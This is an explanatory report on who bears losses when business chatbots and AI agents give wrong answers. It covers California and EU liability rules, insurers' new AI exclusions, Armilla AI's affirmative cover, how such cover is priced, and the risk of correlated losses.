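Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). The law would block the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada, but it does not set each company's share of liability. Srinivasan also thinks lawmakers have assumed a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, when companies now combine AI agents from several providers. She wants rules that make such systems traceable to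 be in place before courts have to improvise.

### The European rules from 9 December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. According to Agent Liability, an anonymous website, the directive makes AI systems subject to strict liability, so the injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. If several companies contributed to the same damage, the claimant can recover the whole amount from any of them. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, which partly addresses Smith's worry.

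The shop could not use the directive to recover its losses, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. A customer who missed out on a refund has suffered none of these. A deployer might even be liable under the directive, because a company that sells an AI system under its own name can count as the manufacturer.

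A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made claims based on fault easier to prove. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because lawmakers were not close to agreement, and did so later that year. The EU kept AI in its separate directive on product liability. The two directives are easy to confuse, and Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a commentator's essay, incorrectly states that European product liability does not cover AI systems because the EU reversed course.

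### Gaps in the law and gaps in the contract

The shop's $440,000 loss is mostly a contract problem. Courts know how to enforce a liability cap between two businesses, and the use of AI doesn't make the clause harder to interpret. The IAPP suggests that courts may override such clauses when they violate public policy, but a refund dispute between companies is unlikely to qualify. Unless the shop negotiates a higher cap or an insurer pays, it bears the loss because it agreed to the cap.

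Physical and psychological injury is different because the law already has rules for it, though it is unclear how they apply to a chatbot. A trial in Garcia might have answered that question for one court. The European directive will probably produce answers sooner than American case law because it already defines software as a product.

The law leaves a gap for people who lose only money and have no contract with the company at fault. If the shop goes bankrupt, its misled customers may be unable to recover from the vendor in tort, and the new European rules do not cover them. A deployer that builds its own chatbot on a free open model is also exposed, because it has no vendor to indemnify it and the directive exempts free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

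## Why insurers are excluding AI and what Ramakrishnan wants instead

After collecting from its vendor, the shop still owes $440,000, and it would probably turn next to its own insurer. Whether the insurer pays depends on which policies the shop bought, and insurers wrote most of those policies without AI in mind.

### How a refund claim meets the older policies

A general liability policy is standard business insurance against claims by outsiders for injury, property damage and a short list of other wrongs, such as defamation, that insurers call "personal and advertising injury". The insurer first checks whether the policy covers the kind of harm claimed. It then looks for an exclusion, wording that removes a kind of loss from cover, and finally applies the deductible and the policy's limit. The shop's claim fails at the first step because its customers lost refunds and nobody was hurt,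 so the insurer can refuse it without mentioning AI.

A hardware shop whose chatbot told a customer to mix bleach with an acid cleaner would have a stronger claim. The policy covers harms like the customer's lung injury, and its traditional wording doesn't exclude them just because software gave the advice.

A technology errors and omissions policy covers technology companies against claims that their product or service failed and cost someone money. This fits the refund problem much better. A clothing shop may well not have such a policy, but the vendor probably does. If the shop claims against the vendor, the vendor's insurer asks whether the vendor made a negligent error in its service. If it did, the insurer pays what the vendor legally owes, which the contract limits to $60,000. Neither policy pays any of the $440,000.

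Silent AI cover exists when a policy might cover AI losses but neither includes nor excludes them by name. It leads to disputes because each insurer can argue that the loss belongs under another policy. The vendor's insurer might say that a model that gave a plausible wrong answer was working as built, so nobody made an error. Its cyber insurer would say that nobody broke in. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* calls one part of this problem "classification risk", because the customer's lawyers choose how to describe the claim, and their description can determine which policy applies. An insurer that never asked about AI when it set the premium also has a reason to resist paying. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think-tank paper from September 2026, cites an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents falls under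 silent cover that nobody has priced.

There is still little evidence of such disputes in court. CSIS cites a Delaware ruling that more than 20 insurers had no duty to defend Meta against claims of social media addiction, but that case was not about AI. The prediction is based mostly on cyberattacks, where insurers and customers argued over whether old policies covered the attacks until Lloyd's made its syndicates state whether each policy did.

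### What the new exclusions remove

Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made three optional exclusions for generative AI available in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of each:

| Form | What an insurer removes by adding it |
|---|---|
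| CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage arising from generative AI, under the part of the cover for products sold and work completed |

These forms would hurt the hardware shop but make no difference to the clothing shop, whose general liability policy didn't cover lost refunds anyway. Much of the commentary on AI exclusions leaves this out. For a company mainly worried about a chatbot costing customers money, the wording of errors and omissions policies matters far more than these forms.

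W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote its "absolute" exclusion for those policies and for policies that protect directors and managers of benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the text, which removes cover for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, and mentions promises "made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent". A company with this exclusion would have struggled to claim for a case like Moffatt's.

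Even so, the result would be uncertain. Berkley defines AI as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce an output. A chatbot that repeats sentences staff wrote in advance arguably doesn't infer anything, and Air Canada's may have worked that way. CSIS worries that, because the exclusion applies to "alleged" use, a claimant's lawyer could remove a defendant's cover just by mentioning AI. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage*, a law firm's advice to policyholders, points out that courts require exclusions to be clear and read them narrowly, in favour of cover. An insurer would probably struggle to defend refusing to pay for a warehouse accident because the company also used an AI scheduling tool.

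### Available, filed and in use

According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, most of them using Verisk's forms. CSIS also cites an April 2026 report that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests. Approval lets an insurer add an exclusion to its policies but does not require it to. AIG obtained that option and said it had no current plans to use it. Intact, a Canadian insurer, has refused to adopt broad exclusions.

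Nobody seems to know how many policies now contain an AI exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, expected rapid adoption but thought the extent might not be clear until customers renewed their policies. She also thought insurers might hesitate because a policy that excludes something every business uses is hard to sell. In October the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh was still warning about what a broad exclusion "could" do, as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Insurers have therefore prepared for the "retreat" in CSIS's title, but it is less certain how far they have carried it out.

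Some insurers restrict AI coverage without excluding it entirely. Rough Notes' *AI Exclusions* reports that Chubb covers some AI losses but excludes incidents that cause "widespread" losses at once, while QBE sets a separate limit for them.

Insurers are cautious mainly because they lack the information to set a price. In a Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants, which CSIS quotes, most answers reflected "views and opinions rather than data". The few known losses vary too widely for their average to help an insurer predict the next claim. CSIS lists both Air Canada's C$812 and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. Insurers are also concerned about lawsuits. According to CSIS, the widely repeated figure of 978% growth in American generative AI lawsuits between 2021 and 2025 refers to the cumulative total, which can only rise. The data come from Testudo, which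 sells AI insurance. McMullin told Insurance Journal that most AI litigation so far has been about issues such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination, so it provides little evidence about claims over wrong answers to customers.

### Ramakrishnan's case for separate cover

Ramakrishnan told an industry conference in New York in 2025 that technology errors and omissions policies "silently" cover AI risks but do not deal adequately with them, Thaler reported in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*. Ramakrishnan's examples were lawsuits over a model that discriminated against someone and a model that failed and caused a financial loss.

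Armilla AI's *Silent AI Is Out, Affirmative Coverage Is In* (2025), an unsigned marketing post from March of that year, had already argued that silent cyber cover ended in disputes and exclusions and that AI was next. It recommended affirmative AI cover, which names the AI failures it will pay for. When exclusions began to spread, Ramakrishnan said in a company announcement (Armilla AI, 2026) that most policies "weren't designed for generative AI or AI agents".

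That is true, but a policy can cover losses from a technology it was not designed for. Jones Day expects several older kinds of policy to pay for AI losses. Insurance against employment claims, for instance, may cover discrimination by a hiring tool, which weakens the first of Ramakrishnan's two examples. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* points out that the rush to add exclusions suggests policies without them may cover AI. CSIS also reports that two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, expect fears about insuring AI to prove exaggerated or unwarranted, partly because existing policies are already paying some claims.

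Ramakrishnan concedes, by using the word "silently", that the older policies provide some cover. He disagrees with the lawyers about how far a company should rely on it. A small vendor facing a claim that could bankrupt it has more reason to pay for certainty than a large company with good lawyers, which may be content to argue with its insurer after a loss.

Exclusions help Armilla by giving customers a reason to buy what it sells, but they may help less than it seems. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers, and more than 90% said they needed cover for AI threats, according to CSIS. But the head of the specialty broker CRC Specialty thinks it may take real losses before customers buy, as Snape (2026) reported in *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*. The broker is probably the better guide to sales, because people can say yes in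 a survey without committing to buy anything.

### What Armilla's policies pay for

Armilla's liability policy pays when someone else claims against the policyholder. The claims it covers, according to the January 2026 announcement, include financial loss from hallucinations (plausible but false output), inaccuracies or a decline in performance, as well as defamation, wrong decisions by AI agents, leaks of private data, damage to other people's property, and the cost of investigations under AI regulations. The clothing shop's loss is a financial loss of the first kind. Covering such losses is the best argument for the product, since the shop's general liability policy would pay nothing and the vendor's insurance could not pay more than the vendor owed.

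The trigger for a payment is less clear. The original policy required a fall in accuracy rather than a single mistake, which suits a risk that Ramakrishnan describes as "not a matter of if". If accuracy fell from 95% to 85% over 10,000 answers, the policyholder would bear any losses from the 500 expected errors, and the insurer would be concerned with the additional 1,000. The 2026 announcement mentions hallucinations and "measurable underperformance" as separate causes of loss, which suggests a wider trigger, but it does not specify whether the old threshold still applies.

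The same announcement calls the policy "all-risks", which in insurance usually means that it covers every cause of loss except those it excludes. The exclusions are therefore the most important part for a buyer to read, but the announcement doesn't list any. A buyer should ask in particular whether the policy covers errors the buyer knew about before purchase, and failures that hit many policyholders at once.

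The policy pays up to $25 million per organisation, a limit that some websites have misreported as a funding round. The insurers, which CSIS names as Chaucer and Axis Capital, would pay claims from their own money rather than Armilla's, so they would suffer most directly if Armilla misjudged a risk.

The performance warranty protects the buyer of an AI product instead, and pays whether or not anyone sues. Munich Re has sold similar protection, called aiSure, since 2018. Munich Re and the customer agree on a target error rate or accuracy, and Munich Re pays if the system does worse. Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* describes this kind of loss as mostly uninsured. Armilla still advertises the warranty, but the 2026 announcement does not explain its terms.

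Vanguard AI, which Armilla launched with Chaucer in February 2026, pairs two policies. Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* (2026) explains that Chaucer's policy covers hacking, outages and failures of technology services, with limits of $10 million. Armilla's covers wrong outputs, underperformance and the actions of AI agents where no cyber incident has occurred, with limits of $25 million or more. Rules agreed in advance set how a loss that involves both is divided. Ramakrishnan said customers would therefore "avoid post-loss debates" about which policy should pay.

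He is probably right about the simplest disputes. If a hacker changed the refund deadline in the shop's records and the chatbot repeated it, two unrelated insurers could argue for months over who should pay, whereas Chaucer and Armilla have already agreed how to split the bill. But someone still has to decide which kind of failure occurred. If the vendor connected the model to the wrong document, the loss could count as a failure of technology services or as a wrong AI output. The announcement does not include the rules for settling this, and those rules would not bind the customer's other insurers.

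According to the announcement, Chaucer and Armilla remove AI liability from the cyber and technology cover and put it in Armilla's policy. Chaucer also backs Armilla, so it helps create the gap that Armilla's policy fills, and the gap is not simply one left by other insurers. Customers may still gain from the clarity and the separate limit, but they would need to compare the price of both policies with that of one older policy that might have paid for the same loss.

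### Pricing without years of claims

Insurers usually base prices on past claims. Ramakrishnan told Thaler that Armilla can set prices without them because it has tested hundreds of AI systems and has "a ton of data" on how likely they are to fail in different uses and what the failures could cost.

The expected yearly cost of small errors is roughly

$$\text{cost} = N \times p \times q \times c$$

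where $N$ is the number of answers the system gives, $p$ the share that are wrong, $q$ the share of wrong answers that lead to a paid claim, and $c$ the average payment. Testing is a good way to estimate $p$. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a year and testing shows that 0.1% are wrong, which makes 1,000 errors. If one error in 1,000 leads to a $1,000 payment, the insurer pays $1,000 a year. If one in 20 does, it pays $50,000. The difference comes from how customers, lawyers and courts behave, and no test of the model can measure that.

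Rare, large failures are harder still. Imagine, generously, that each of Armilla's 500 or so evaluations were as informative as a full year of use, and that none of the systems had suffered a disaster. The highest yearly disaster rate $r$ reasonably consistent with that record, at the usual 95% confidence level, solves

$$(1-r)^{500} = 0.05$$

and comes to about 0.6%. With Armilla's $5 million limit for one model, the expected cost would be up to $30,000 a year. A rate of 0.01% would fit the same record and cost $500. An insurer that charged for the lower rate when the higher one was true would lose a great deal of money.

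Comparing the failure rates Armilla predicted with the claims its insurers later paid would test Ramakrishnan's claim, but neither the interview nor the 2026 announcements include that comparison. The policy was first sold in April 2025, so it has had little time to produce claims. The lack of data is a reason to treat the prices as informed guesses, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Ramakrishnan could put more weight on a stronger argument for testing. According to CSIS, the most basic obstacle is that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or how the customers control them. Companies with the riskiest systems are then the keenest to buy, and any company may become careless once it has cover. An insurer that tests before it sells can turn away the worst systems and price cover for the rest more accurately. CSIS says cyber insurers never developed a comparable way of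 checking their customers' security. The advantage lasts only while the test stays relevant, and a vendor can change the underlying model soon afterwards.

### One fault, thousands of claims

Correlated losses are many losses from one cause, such as a fault in a model that thousands of companies use. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, whom CSIS quotes, said that what insurers cannot afford is one AI provider's mistake that ends up as "1,000 or 10,000 losses". A limit on each policy protects the insurer against one very unlucky customer. It does much less when many customers are unlucky together. If 1,000 policyholders each reached a $5 million limit for the same model, the bill would be

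$$1{,}000 \times \$5 \text{ million} = \$5 \text{ billion}$$

This is an extreme case. Each company gives a model its own instructions and documents, so a fault that ruins one company's chatbot may not affect another's. Insurers can also limit how many customers they cover on any one model. Ordinary software carries a similar danger. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. The danger is greater with AI because so many businesses rely on the same few model developers.

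The developers themselves have trouble finding enough insurance. OpenAI had reportedly arranged cover of up to $300 million by October 2025, according to CSIS. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it disclosed that its insurance had not fully paid for its copyright settlement, as Sellers reported. It also warned that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that Anthropic thought even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe. Companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, and Anthropic had in mind events far worse than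 a wrong refund deadline. Still, Anthropic gave this warning even though it would benefit from reassuring investors.

CSIS proposes that the American government prepare to pay for the most extreme losses, above a layer that the industry funds, as it does for nuclear accidents. According to the paper, the research was sponsored by Fathom, a nonprofit that also came up with another of its proposals, to license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Without government support, Armilla's backers could limit their exposure by excluding widespread failures, as Chubb has. Their policyholders would then be covered for a fault in their own chatbot, but not if the model behind it failed everywhere at once.
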